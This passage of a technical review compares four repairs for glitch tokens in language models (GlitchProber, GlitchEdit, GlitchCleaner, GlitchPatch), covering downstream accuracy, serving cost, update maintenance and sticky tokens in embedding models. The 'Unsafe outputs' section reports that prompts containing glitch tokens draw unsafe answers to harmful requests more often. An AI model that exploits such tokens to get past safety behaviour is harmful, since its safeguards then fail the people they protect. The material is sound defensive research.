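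The regression rate also does not show whether a replacement harms tasks that the model already handled well with a glitch token. About 20% of the listed tokens in Qwen3.8-27B failed only the length task. The model may have understood many of them well in ordinary text, and it now reads them in pieces. If a replacement makes one of these words harder to understand, the regression rate stays at zero because it covers only tokens listed as normal. The selection probes limit this risk for repeating, spelling and counting, but none of them tests whether the model understands the string's meaning.

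This replacement may also cause proofreading errors. Chat models can barely distinguish an unusual split from a misspelling, so they may tell a user that a correctly spelled word is wrong.

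## What repair changes in downstream tasks

Each method's developers tested it on different models, tokens and prompts, so their published repair rates can't be compared directly. Tang and colleagues ran four repairs on the same 265,098 glitch tokens in ten models. They also tested whether repaired tokens work in tasks closer to real use, such as answering a question about a product or completing code.

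### Four repairs on the same tokens

| Method | What it changes | Average repair rate | Range over ten models | Glitch rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 12.4% to 36.2% | 11.4% |
| GlitchEdit | Embedding rows | 58.4% | 50.8% to 66.4% | 6.3% |
| GlitchCleaner | A trained adapter | 70.7% | 59.1% to 81.3% | 4.5% |
| GlitchPatch | Input token IDs | 85.1% | 80.5% to 91.0% | 2.3% |

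Before repair, the average glitch rate was 14.9%. The four methods rank in the same order in every model, but the gap between the top two varies widely. GlitchPatch leads GlitchCleaner by 5.4 points in GLM-4.7-Flash and 23.9 points in DeepSeek-VL2. The three methods that work inside the model do poorly in DeepSeek-VL2, while GlitchPatch does about as well there as in the other models.

Two of these averages are far below the figures in the methods' own papers. Zhang and colleagues reported 50% for GlitchProber, and Fan and colleagues reported 87% for GlitchCleaner.

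The choice of models can't explain all of the difference. Both groups tested GlitchCleaner on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fan and colleagues, who developed it, found that it repaired 95.1% of glitch tokens, while Tang and colleagues later found that it repaired 68.1%. The gap is similar for Mistral-7B, although the groups tested different versions. Fan and colleagues reported 94.8% for version 0.1 and 93.7% for version 0.3, and Tang and colleagues reported 67.5% for version 0.2.

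The broader test doesn't seem to explain it either. When Tang and colleagues counted only the tokens that fail repetition, the four averages fell slightly, to 22.9%, 56.1%, 68.3% and 82.2%. They don't say whether a repaired token in this smaller set had to pass all three tasks or only repetition. If it had to pass all three, the broader test could still account for part of the gap.

Differences in prompts and implementation probably matter more. Fan and colleagues tested GlitchCleaner with the same prompt they had used to train it, which included the opening words of the answer. Tang and colleagues used their own test, which doesn't supply those words. They also kept the adapter at its original rank of 4, although it had to handle three tasks and cover as many as 48,287 tokens in one model. A larger adapter might have repaired more.

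The later study also changed GlitchProber slightly. The method identifies neurons that stay off for every normal token in a reference sample. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10% of the normal tokens, which would be about 22,600 in the larger Gemma 4 model, whereas the later study used 2,000 in every model. With fewer reference tokens, more neurons can appear to be always off by chance, so the correction may have suppressed some that it should have left alone.

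GlitchPatch's developers, most of whom had also worked on GlitchEdit, ran this comparison. They made some effort to be fair, for example by searching for suitable layers for GlitchProber in each model. But no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison, and the developers promise to release their code only when the paper is published. The closest thing to an independent check is the run by Fan and colleagues, which measured GlitchProber's side effects but not its repair rate.

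The evidence that GlitchProber ranks last is fairly strong, because both later groups found that it performed much worse than GlitchCleaner. GlitchPatch's lead is less certain. It averages 14 points higher than GlitchCleaner, but the two groups' measurements of GlitchCleaner on a single model differ by 27 points.

### Questions, copying and code

A token can pass the repetition, spelling and length tests and still be useless in a real request. To check for this, Tang and colleagues ran the repaired models on the three practical tasks mentioned earlier, with the same 2,000 randomly chosen glitch tokens from each of five models:

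- **Entity questions.** The model answers a question about something whose name contains the token. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judges whether the answer is relevant to the named entity.
- **Verbatim copying.** The model repeats a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens that includes the glitch token. Apart from differences in spacing, the copy has to be exact.
- **Code identifiers.** The model receives the start of a function that uses the string as a variable or function name, and completes it. The answer counts as correct if the completion uses the name properly.

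They did not select tokens that any method had repaired. If a method had no repair for a token, the model processed it as before. The table gives average accuracy over the five models.

| Task | Unrepaired | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity questions | 43.7% | 45.2% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 69.3% |
| Verbatim copying | 39.5% | 41.3% | 47.0% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
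| Code identifiers | 52.6% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 61.3% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 46.8% | 51.9% | 57.9% | 67.8% |

Every method improved every task in every model, and GlitchPatch always produced the largest gain. Its biggest improvement was in copying with Llama 3.1 70B, from 45.2% to 74.1%, and its smallest was in code with GLM-4.7-Flash, from 53.8% to 68.4%. With 10,000 tokens per task, chance can't explain differences of this size.

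These results are better evidence than the repair rates, because the repair rates measure the same three skills that GlitchPatch uses to choose its replacements. Copying a sentence is still close to repetition, but entity questions and code are further from what the method was tuned for. Even so, entity questions improved almost as much as copying.

GlitchPatch removed a net 45% of the failures on entity questions, 43% on copying and 33% on code. The figure may be lower for code because more of those failures had nothing to do with the token. A model can misread a function's purpose and use a variable wrongly even when it has no trouble with the name.

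The entity score is also limited because the judge assessed whether an answer was relevant to the entity, which is an easier standard to meet than correctness. An answer that correctly identifies an icon library but gives the wrong installation command could still count as a success. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 94% of the 50 answers they checked, but they were also assessing relevance rather than correctness.

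### How much a passed test is worth

GlitchPatch could have done best on these tasks just because it repaired more tokens. To account for this, the next table divides each method's average gain by the share of glitch tokens it repaired in the same five models. The repair rates cover all the glitch tokens in each model, so they only approximate the rates in the samples of 2,000.

| Method | Repair rate, five models | Average gain, three tasks | Extra correct answers per 100 repaired tokens |
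|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 25.4% | 1.6 points | 6 |
| GlitchEdit | 58.6% | 6.7 points | 11 |
| GlitchCleaner | 71.3% | 12.7 points | 18 |
| GlitchPatch | 84.7% | 22.6 points | 27 |

Repairing a token with GlitchPatch brings more than four times the benefit of repairing one with GlitchProber, although both repaired tokens pass the same three tests. This fits the earlier concern that GlitchCleaner's adapter partly memorizes answers to short requests, whereas GlitchPatch gives the model ordinary pieces that it can combine into a word.

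Another possible explanation is that the weaker methods mostly repair tokens with mild faults, which the models already handled well in the three tasks, so there was less to gain from each repair. Scoring all four methods only on the tokens that all four had repaired would settle the question.

Even with GlitchPatch, passing the token tests doesn't guarantee useful behaviour. GlitchPatch left about 15% of the glitch tokens in these models unrepaired, and overall task accuracy averaged 67.8%. Even if the models failed every task with unrepaired tokens, their accuracy on the repaired ones was only 80%, so they failed at least a fifth of the tasks with repaired tokens. If the unrepaired tokens instead did as well as the average glitch token before repair, accuracy on the repaired ones was about 72%.

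### No score for normal tokens

Some of the remaining 32.2% of failures would occur even after a perfect repair, because models also make copying mistakes and write faulty code when every word in the prompt is familiar. Tang and colleagues report no score for normal tokens on the same three tasks, so we cannot tell what score a perfect repair would reach.

How much of the gap between glitch and normal tokens GlitchPatch closed depends heavily on the missing figure, which is the models' score when the sentences, questions and functions contained normal tokens. If that score was 75%, GlitchPatch closed 76% of the gap, but if it was 95%, GlitchPatch closed only 45%.

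A study of a related fault shows how a control helps. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) examines text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can compare texts. Some tokens, called sticky tokens, distort the similarity scores between sentences when they appear in them. The study inserted either sticky tokens or randomly chosen normal tokens into the texts of standard tests. For one small model, the score on SciFact, a test of finding scientific evidence, changed as follows:

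| Inserted tokens | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.76 | |
| Normal | 44.58 | −2.6% |
| Sticky | 26.76 | −41.5% |

The middle row shows that nearly all of the damage comes from the sticky tokens, rather than from adding stray tokens in general. On NFCorpus, a medical search test, the same model lost 0.6% with normal tokens and 52.3% with sticky ones. A larger model lost only 1.7% on SciFact with sticky tokens, so the harm also depends heavily on the model.

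A control for glitch tokens would use normal tokens of similar length and type. Questions about entities would need extra care because glitch tokens often come from obscure names, and a model may fail a question about a little-known username because it never learned anything about the person. Matching entities by how often they appear in the training data would separate failures caused by missing knowledge from those caused by a faulty embedding, but the developers of most models don't publish that data.

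### Does the following text become easier to predict?

Prediction loss gives a view of repair that doesn't depend on a judge or on exact copying. As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −Σ log p(t(i) | all earlier tokens)

For each of the ten models, Tang and colleagues sampled 1,000 glitch tokens and had GPT-5.6-Terra write a passage of about 200 tokens around each one. Each passage contained the token's string once, in its first half. They then measured the loss in two ways. A lower loss means that the model assigned the text a higher probability.

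| Reduction in loss | GlitchProber | GlitchEdit | GlitchCleaner | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage, per byte | 1.4% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| The 32 tokens after the string | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 3.8% |

The first measure divides the loss by the number of bytes because GlitchPatch increases the number of tokens without changing the text. This makes the passages comparable but mixes two effects. The model has to predict the glitch string itself and may give the single token an extremely low probability.

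Suppose the model gives an anomalous token a probability of 10⁻⁸, which adds 18.4 to the loss. If GlitchPatch replaces the token with two pieces that have probabilities of 1% and 20%, they add only 6.2. In a passage with a total loss of 400, this alone lowers the loss by 3%, even if the model's predictions for the rest of the passage don't improve. This reduction is irrelevant for a string in a user's prompt, because the model doesn't have to generate the prompt.

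The second measure avoids the problem because the 32 tokens after the string are the same with and without the repair. Their loss can fall only if the model gets more useful information from the earlier text. The loss fell by a modest 3.8%, which would raise a typical probability of 8.2% for these tokens to about 9.0%. This average includes cases where GlitchPatch left the token alone. Where it repaired the token, the loss fell by 4.4%.

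This result is the clearest sign that replacement improves more than copying and spelling. The continuation was not written to test the string's letters, so the model must be using something else, presumably the string's meaning or the kind of text it belongs to. The reductions appeared in all ten models and ranged from 3.1% to 4.5%. GlitchCleaner came close to GlitchPatch in GLM-4.7-Flash, with a reduction of 3.0% compared with 3.4%, and the two methods' repair rates were also closest in that model.

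### Questions about neighbouring words

Repairing a glitch token appears to do little harm to how models handle neighbouring words. Tang and colleagues asked 1,500 questions about these words, and the unrepaired models answered 89.4% correctly. Accuracy was 0.1 percentage points lower with GlitchPatch, 0.3 with GlitchEdit, 0.5 with GlitchCleaner and 0.7 with GlitchProber.

These are net losses of one to eleven answers. GlitchEdit, for example, corrected six wrong answers but made eleven right answers wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

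GlitchProber's loss of 0.7 points looked more like a real effect, but a second test casts doubt on it. The first test sampled only tokens that at least one method had repaired. The second sampled 500 tokens from all the glitch tokens, and every method stayed within 0.1 points of the unrepaired score. GlitchProber repairs nearly as large a share of the second sample as of the first, so a real loss should have appeared again, at about 0.6 points. However, the second sample was smaller, so chance could have hidden the loss.

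No repair improved these answers either, although GlitchPatch made the following text more predictable. These results are compatible because the questions depended only on normal words and the models already answered about nine in ten correctly, so a better reading of the glitch token could help little. A glitch token seems to cause most of its errors when the request is about that token.

### Unsafe outputs

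Tang and colleagues also measured how often models gave unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful prompts per model, all of which contained a glitch token:

| Repair | Average | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3.8-27B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 17.3% | 22.1% | 30.9% |
| GlitchProber | 21.2% | 15.8% | 19.6% | 28.3% |
| GlitchCleaner | 15.6% | 11.2% | 14.1% | 21.4% |
| GlitchEdit | 8.8% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 12.7% |
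| GlitchPatch | 6.1% | 4.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% |

GPT-5.6-Terra judged the answers, and in a check of 100 it agreed with two human annotators 93% of the time.

In these three models, GlitchEdit repaired fewer glitch tokens than GlitchCleaner (about 60% versus 73%) but removed more of the unsafe outputs (62% versus 33%). Tang and colleagues attribute the larger reduction in unsafe outputs to GlitchEdit's design, which targets unsafe behaviour directly.

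The 8.8% can't be compared directly with the 2.87% that Tang and colleagues reported when they introduced GlitchEdit. The rate without repair in their study was 96.36%, about four times the rate in the later study, so the prompts, the models or the judging must have differed greatly. GlitchEdit might have done worse in the later study because the newer models are harder to repair, or because the remaining unsafe answers had little to do with glitch tokens.

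This comparison also lacks a control, because the later study doesn't give the unsafe rate for the same requests without glitch tokens. The table is consistent with a rate of 5%, which would mean that GlitchPatch removed nearly all of the extra risk the tokens caused. It is also consistent with a rate of 20%, which would mean that the tokens added only 3.4 points and the repairs made the models more cautious than they normally are.

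### Why general benchmarks barely change

Developers usually check a modified model on general benchmarks, but these can miss both a glitch token and its repair. Tang and colleagues ran ten models on 3,164 questions each from MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic) and HumanEval (programming). GlitchPatch had a replacement to make in only 489 of the 31,640 cases (1.5%). The repair changed whether the answer was right in seven of these, correcting five answers and making two wrong.

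The models had failed 166 of the 489 cases before the repair. Correcting all of them would have raised the overall share of correct answers by only about half a percentage point. A benchmark like this can rule out widespread damage from a repair, but it can't show that the repair works.

The average benchmark score is also poor at distinguishing the four methods. In the three models where Tang and colleagues compared them, GlitchPatch changed the average by at most 0.025 points, and the other repairs lowered it by 0.04 to 0.18 points. The average weights the four benchmarks equally, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so one HumanEval problem changes the average by 0.15 points. One extra failure there and one on another benchmark would lower the average by 0.18 points.

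The benchmark data also provide a rough version of the control that the three practical tasks lack. Readers can calculate the accuracy on all questions from the published counts and compare it with the accuracy on questions that contain a replaceable glitch token.

| Benchmark | Cases with a replacement | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, these cases, unrepaired | Accuracy, these cases, repaired |
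|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 221 | 57.2% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 118 | 81.3% | 75.4% | 77.1% |
| GSM8K | 49 | 84.7% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| HumanEval | 101 | 60.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

The unrepaired models did worse than usual on two benchmarks, about the same on one and better on one. They got 66.1% of the 489 cases right, compared with the 66.4% expected if they had done as well as on the average question in each benchmark. This comparison ignores differences in how many cases each model contributed, but it gives no sign that glitch tokens lowered benchmark scores.

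On the practical tasks, by contrast, the unrepaired models were right only 45.2% of the time, partly because those tasks made the model use the string. In a benchmark question, the glitch token may be a word fragment that the model can ignore, or a token that fails only the length test and causes no trouble in a sentence.

For the practical tasks, the researchers drew glitch tokens evenly from the vocabulary, so an obscure username was as likely to be chosen as a fragment that appears every day. In benchmark questions, tokens appear about as often as they do in ordinary writing, and the most frequent tokens have probably had more training. The gain of 22.6 points is therefore an average across the listed glitch tokens, and the average chatbot user would notice a much smaller improvement. But someone whose database has a field called "fortawesome_id" encounters the same glitch token in every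 query.

There is some independent evidence that poorly trained tokens can affect performance on ordinary tasks. Sawada and Goyal compared groups of inputs where a small change in tokenization caused a large change in performance with groups where a large change in tokenization had little effect. The shortest embedding in the sensitive groups tended to be shorter than in the robust ones, as would happen if the sensitive groups contained more under-trained tokens. This is only a correlation, since they did not repair the tokens and measure performance again.

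## Applying and maintaining repairs in deployed models

Companies that offer a chatbot often don't control the model behind it, which limits the repairs they can use. The model's developer can change the weights. A hosting company may run a checkpoint that it has tested and doesn't want to alter. A customer who uses a model through an API can usually send only text.

### Who can apply which repair

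| Repair | What has to change | Developer with the weights | Host with a frozen checkpoint | Customer who sends text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchEdit | Embedding rows | Yes | No | No |
| GlitchProber | Activations during inference | Yes | No | No |
| GlitchCleaner | Added adapter weights | Yes | No | No |
| GlitchPatch | Token IDs on their way to the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Placeholders and other rewriting | The text of the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |

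A host usually has the weight files and can edit them, but it would then have to repeat its testing. Tang and colleagues point out that most providers build a checkpoint into a production system with verified GPU code, version control and regression tests, and that any change inside the model can invalidate those checks. A replacement table stays outside the model, and the host can switch it off at once if something goes wrong. Because GlitchPatch evaluates candidate replacements only by the model's answers, the host can also build the table without reading any activations.

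Customers can find glitch tokens without access to the weights if the tokenizer is public. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a January 2025 post, describes such a search on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its author extracted the vocabulary from the tokenizer and used the paid API to ask DeepSeek-V3 to repeat each of 70,698 tokens, with two wordings of the request.

A customer can sometimes avoid a glitch token by changing the characters next to it. A commenter on the DeepSeek post noticed that "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is normally a single token, but a quotation mark directly before it merges with the underscore, and the tokenizer splits the rest into "POST", "SU" and other pieces. The model then receives the same string in ordinary pieces, much as it would with GlitchPatch. This works only where the tokenizer has a suitable merge. Most glitch tokens stay intact inside quotation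 marks, since the standard repetition prompts put them in quotation marks and the models still fail.

Customers can also check the output. If the model's task is to copy a database key, a program can compare the key in the answer with the original and reject any mismatch. This check doesn't detect a fluent answer about the wrong product.

### The 2023 ChatGPT patch

On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their original post that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. The same strings still caused very strange behaviour in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying its models directly, particularly with davinci-instruct, an older GPT-3 model. A company can therefore fix a fault in its main product but leave it in another model that customers still use.

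Outsiders could not tell what OpenAI had changed, because filtering the text, changing the tokenizer and retraining the model could each have produced the same improvement. Rumbelow and Watkins had already found ChatGPT hard to study because it was changing from day to day. When they first asked it to repeat " Smartstocks", it answered "Followers". A couple of weeks later it answered "406", and later still it stopped after the opening quotation mark. A tester who checked only for "Followers" would have recorded the change to "406" as a repair.

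The fix also didn't protect OpenAI's next model. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, June 2023) describes GPT-4 reading the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Rumbelow and Watkins had included that string in a list they published four months earlier.

### The fault in recent models

The DeepSeek search found the same kinds of failure in a much newer model, DeepSeek-V3. The model read " Nameeee" as emoji, acronyms or broken symbols, and when it was asked who John Nameeee was, its answers were about John McCain or John the Baptist. The search is incomplete because its author excluded nearly half of the 128,000 tokens, including most of the Chinese ones.

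According to the post, all of V3's anomalous tokens carry over to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from V3. They can do more damage in R1 because it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it sometimes treats an anomalous token as the control marker that ends the reasoning. The reasoning then breaks off, and the output that follows is confused.

DeepSeek-V3-0324, the March 2025 update to V3, didn't remove the problem either. The January post lists "Kapunoang" among the tokens that V3 treats as nearly blank. When Fan and colleagues tested the updated model, it gave the length of this nine-letter string as 3.

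Outsiders have the vocabulary of OpenAI's recent models but not the main weights. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight models, *gpt-oss*, confirms that their tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used the open embeddings to find suspicious tokens and tried them on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

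Finke then took Chinese tokens with unusually long embedding rows, many of them phrases from gambling and adult websites. He asked several models to translate each token and name its language, four times per model. Of the 49 tokens in the published table, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, those counts were 4 and 32. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the strings themselves are not hard to translate.

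A detector that looks for short rows would not flag these tokens. A commenter on Finke's article warned that many factors affect a row's length and that length alone shouldn't be treated as conclusive. The open weights are useful for choosing which strings to test on GPT-5, but they don't show what GPT-5's rows contain, and only OpenAI could edit those rows.

The 2026 models that Tang and colleagues tested, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, still fail the three-task test on more than a tenth of their vocabularies. Vendors have said little publicly about repairing such tokens. Finke ended his article by offering to help OpenAI fix the problem in its API.

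### Failures that look like glitch tokens

Some of the evidence for glitch tokens in the newest models is doubtful. Tang and colleagues cite the post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, July 2026) as an example in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The post describes a short prompt that refers to text below when no text follows. Instead of asking for the missing text, Claude often invents it, writing as if it were the user. Hruss argues that the model is completing an unfinished prompt, as a base model would. This doesn't require a faulty vocabulary entry. The effect also persists when the prompt is reworded, and a prompt that mentions a proof gets an invented proof.

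Users in the comments disagree about how much the exact characters matter, and some could reproduce the effect only with a particular dash, so a token-level cause remains possible. Asking the model to repeat the dash, or giving it the same character in different tokens, would test this directly.

The reports of a fix resemble those from 2023. One user failed more than 30 times to reproduce the fault on Anthropic's chat website but succeeded through the API, and another concluded that Anthropic had patched the website. Others suspected that the website was sending different accounts to different systems. Failing to reproduce a fault is weak evidence of a repair when users can't see which model or instructions they are getting.

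Tang and colleagues also cite a user's report that GPT-6 fell into an endless repetition loop, but loops are common without glitch tokens. In a 2026 thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, *"Are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user described Claude Opus 4.6 writing "are", one of the most heavily trained tokens, about a thousand times while reasoning. The reply called such loops a known issue and mentioned earlier cases with DeepSeek and Codex.

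Faults in the serving software can also produce nonsense. In February 2024, ChatGPT began writing meaningless sequences of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced this to an update that made GPU code return wrong results in certain configurations. OpenAI corrected the software. Changing the vocabulary would not have helped.

A host can distinguish these cases with the test suggested earlier for length failures, which is to have the model read the same string as ordinary tokens. If a glitch token caused the failure, it should disappear. A software fault would also affect unrelated text, and a model completing an unfinished prompt should still be able to copy every character of the prompt.

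### Build time and speed

Tang and colleagues measured the cost of the four repairs on eight A100 GPUs. The table gives averages over their ten models.

| Repair | Time to build | Added latency |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | 0.89 hours | 0.065% |
| GlitchProber | 2.19 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 4.28 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 10.41 hours | about 1% |

The slowest build, GlitchCleaner's for Llama 3.1 70B, took 22.5 hours. The average GlitchCleaner build uses only 83 GPU-hours, which would cost $167 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, compared with $14 for GlitchPatch. All four repairs started from the same finished list of glitch tokens, so these figures probably exclude the cost of testing the whole vocabulary.

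The latency GlitchPatch adds depends on how often its rules apply. Tang and colleagues assumed that one request in ten contains a token with a rule. The lookup takes about 0.2 milliseconds per request. When a rule applies, the model also processes a few more tokens, which adds 0.33% to 0.71% to that request's latency.

For a large service, GlitchEdit can still use less GPU time overall. It takes 27 more GPU-hours to build than GlitchPatch but adds no latency afterwards. If latency translates directly into GPU time, GlitchPatch's 0.065% increase adds up to 27 GPU-hours after about 42,000 GPU-hours of service. A company with 1,000 GPUs would reach that point in under two days, while one with eight would need about seven months. The difference is so small that the number of tokens repaired should matter more.

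The two available measurements of GlitchProber's speed disagree widely. Fan and colleagues timed Llama-2-7b-chat on one H200 GPU and got these results:

| Version | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 66.30 | 15.1 ms |
| GlitchCleaner | 62.83 | 15.9 ms |
| GlitchProber | 11.82 | 84.6 ms |

GlitchProber increased the time per token by 461%, compared with the 9.2% that Tang and colleagues found. GlitchCleaner increased it by 5.5%, compared with about 1%.

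The slowdown most likely comes from the software, which Fan and colleagues describe as a simple implementation of GlitchProber. It added 69.5 milliseconds per token, or about 7 milliseconds for each of the ten layers GlitchProber corrects in this model. The unmodified model takes about half a millisecond per layer, including its large matrix multiplications. Adding a constant to some activations and dividing others takes far less computation than running a layer. The program may have spent most of the added time copying values between the GPU and main memory, or looping over neurons one by one.

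Fan and colleagues' unmodified model was also slow. In Tang and colleagues' test, Mistral-7B, which is about the same size, read a 512-token prompt and wrote 128 tokens in 0.95 seconds on a single A100, or about 135 tokens per second. That is twice the speed Fan and colleagues got from a newer GPU, so the two groups were probably using very different inference software.

Differences in how many requests needed correction can't explain the gap by themselves. If Fan and colleagues corrected every request and Tang and colleagues only one in ten, a 461% slowdown on corrected requests would still average 46% across all requests. Tang and colleagues also say that GlitchProber has to monitor every request. A host considering it should therefore time it on its own system.

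GlitchCleaner also complicates serving in ways that neither test covers. Servers usually process requests from many users in one batch, and the software has to apply the adapter only to the requests that contain a listed token. In a long chat, a listed token may also first appear after the server has stored its calculations for the earlier messages. The server then has to either recompute them with the adapter on or mix results computed with and without the adapter.

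### Why a repair expires

Each repair is specific to one tokenizer and one set of weights. Tang and colleagues say that GlitchPatch's table needs rebuilding whenever either changes, for example after fine-tuning.

A new tokenizer is the more dangerous change because the same token IDs can stand for different text. Suppose ID 50,000 stood for "rastructure" and the new tokenizer assigns it to "invoice". An old table would turn every "invoice" into "ra" and "structure" before the model saw it. GlitchPatch stores each token's text along with its rule, so the host can prevent this by decoding every ID in the table at startup and refusing to run if any result differs from the stored text.

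That check can't detect fine-tuning, which doesn't change the IDs but may change which tokens fail and which replacements work. Qwen3.6-27B and its successor Qwen3.8-27B both have 248,320 vocabulary entries, but 31,040 fail in the older model and 29,451 in the newer one. If the vocabularies are identical, at least 1,589 tokens changed status. The number is probably higher, since some tokens may have started failing while others stopped.

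A list may also stay largely valid through further training, since the anomalous tokens in DeepSeek's V3 carry over to R1. But one important token, the marker that ends the reasoning, behaves normally in V3 and causes failures in R1. Tang and colleagues did not measure how many of their rules survive fine-tuning, so a host can't assume that an old table is still good enough.

Updating the model affects the other repairs in different ways. GlitchEdit's new rows are part of the weights, so they carry over if the developer fine-tunes the edited model, but they are lost if the developer starts again from the original release. GlitchProber's correction factors come from the old model's activations, and GlitchCleaner's adapter was trained to work with the old weights. Compressing the weights to fewer bits, as many hosts do to save memory, also changes the model, but Tang and colleagues ran all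 their tests at 16-bit precision.

After an update, a careful host would therefore:

1. Run the detection tests on the new checkpoint with its new tokenizer, including tokens that were normal before.
2. Rebuild the repair, and drop the rules for tokens that now work.
3. Test the repaired tokens with new prompts and a sample of the service's real tasks.
4. Test normal tokens for regressions, and check free-form writing if the repair changed tied embeddings.
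5. Release the model and its repair together under one version number, so that a rollback restores both.

Retesting only the old list would be quicker, but it would miss every token that the update broke.

The time needed to rebuild repairs grows with the number of models. A company with 20 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 12 hours on eight A100s to build GlitchPatch tables for all of them, and 144 hours to train the GlitchCleaner adapters. Developers who keep anomalous tokens out of the vocabulary from the start avoid most of this work.

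Customers may not know when a provider has updated a model. *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?* (Świstak, 2026), a Polish article on identifying unknown language models, mentions the discovery in September 2026 that some Chinese providers had been sending users' requests to Anthropic's models without telling the users or Anthropic. The article lists tokens that ruin the answers of Chinese models among the clues to a model's identity. A customer could detect changes in a similar way by sending a few strings that have always failed. If they suddenly succeed, the provider has probably changed the model or repaired the tokens, and the customer needs to retest any workarounds.

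### Pipelines with several models

Many applications use more than one model. In a typical document search, a text-embedding model finds the documents closest to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. If the embedding model misplaces a question about "fortawesome", the language model gets the wrong documents, and even a perfect repair of the language model's token embeddings can't correct that.

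The sticky tokens described earlier are the embedding models' counterpart to glitch tokens. *Sticking to the Mean* found 868 of them in 40 checkpoints from 14 model families. For each model, the study calculates *u*, the average similarity between the model's token embeddings. A token *t* is sticky if inserting it *n* times into one sentence of a pair always brings the pair's similarity close to *u*:

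|Sim(s₁, s₂ with n copies of t) − u| ≤ ε

The tests used eight copies of the token, and the tolerance ε depends on the model. In one small model, *u* is about 0.8, and repeatedly adding the Romanian word "lucrarea" pulls the similarity of sentence pairs towards that value, whatever the sentences are about. Unrelated texts then look similar, so a search can return the wrong document.

A list of glitch tokens doesn't help much in finding sticky tokens. An embedding model doesn't write text, so repetition and spelling tests don't work on it. Many sticky tokens are also ordinary words, such as "village" and "nine" in GritLM-7B. One embedding model's list of sticky tokens also doesn't apply to another. Four of the models with about 7 billion parameters and vocabularies of 32,000 tokens have 2, 17, 31 and 46 sticky tokens.

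The harm from sticky tokens varies. Across the study's search and clustering tests, scores were on average 2.23 points lower with sticky tokens than with normal ones. But when the model instructor-base grouped biology papers by topic, normal tokens lowered its score from 26.40 to 18.05, while sticky tokens lowered it only to 26.05. A single sticky token in a long document may also do much less harm than the repeated insertions that define a sticky token.

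*Sticking to the Mean* offers no repair, although it suggests retraining the tokenizer or constraining the embeddings during training. Replacing sticky tokens at input might work, but GlitchPatch chooses replacements by the model's written answers, so this use would need a different test. One option is to choose the replacements that least change the similarity between known sentence pairs. The operator would then have to recompute the stored vector of every document that contains a replaced token, because vectors from before and after the repair would not be comparable.
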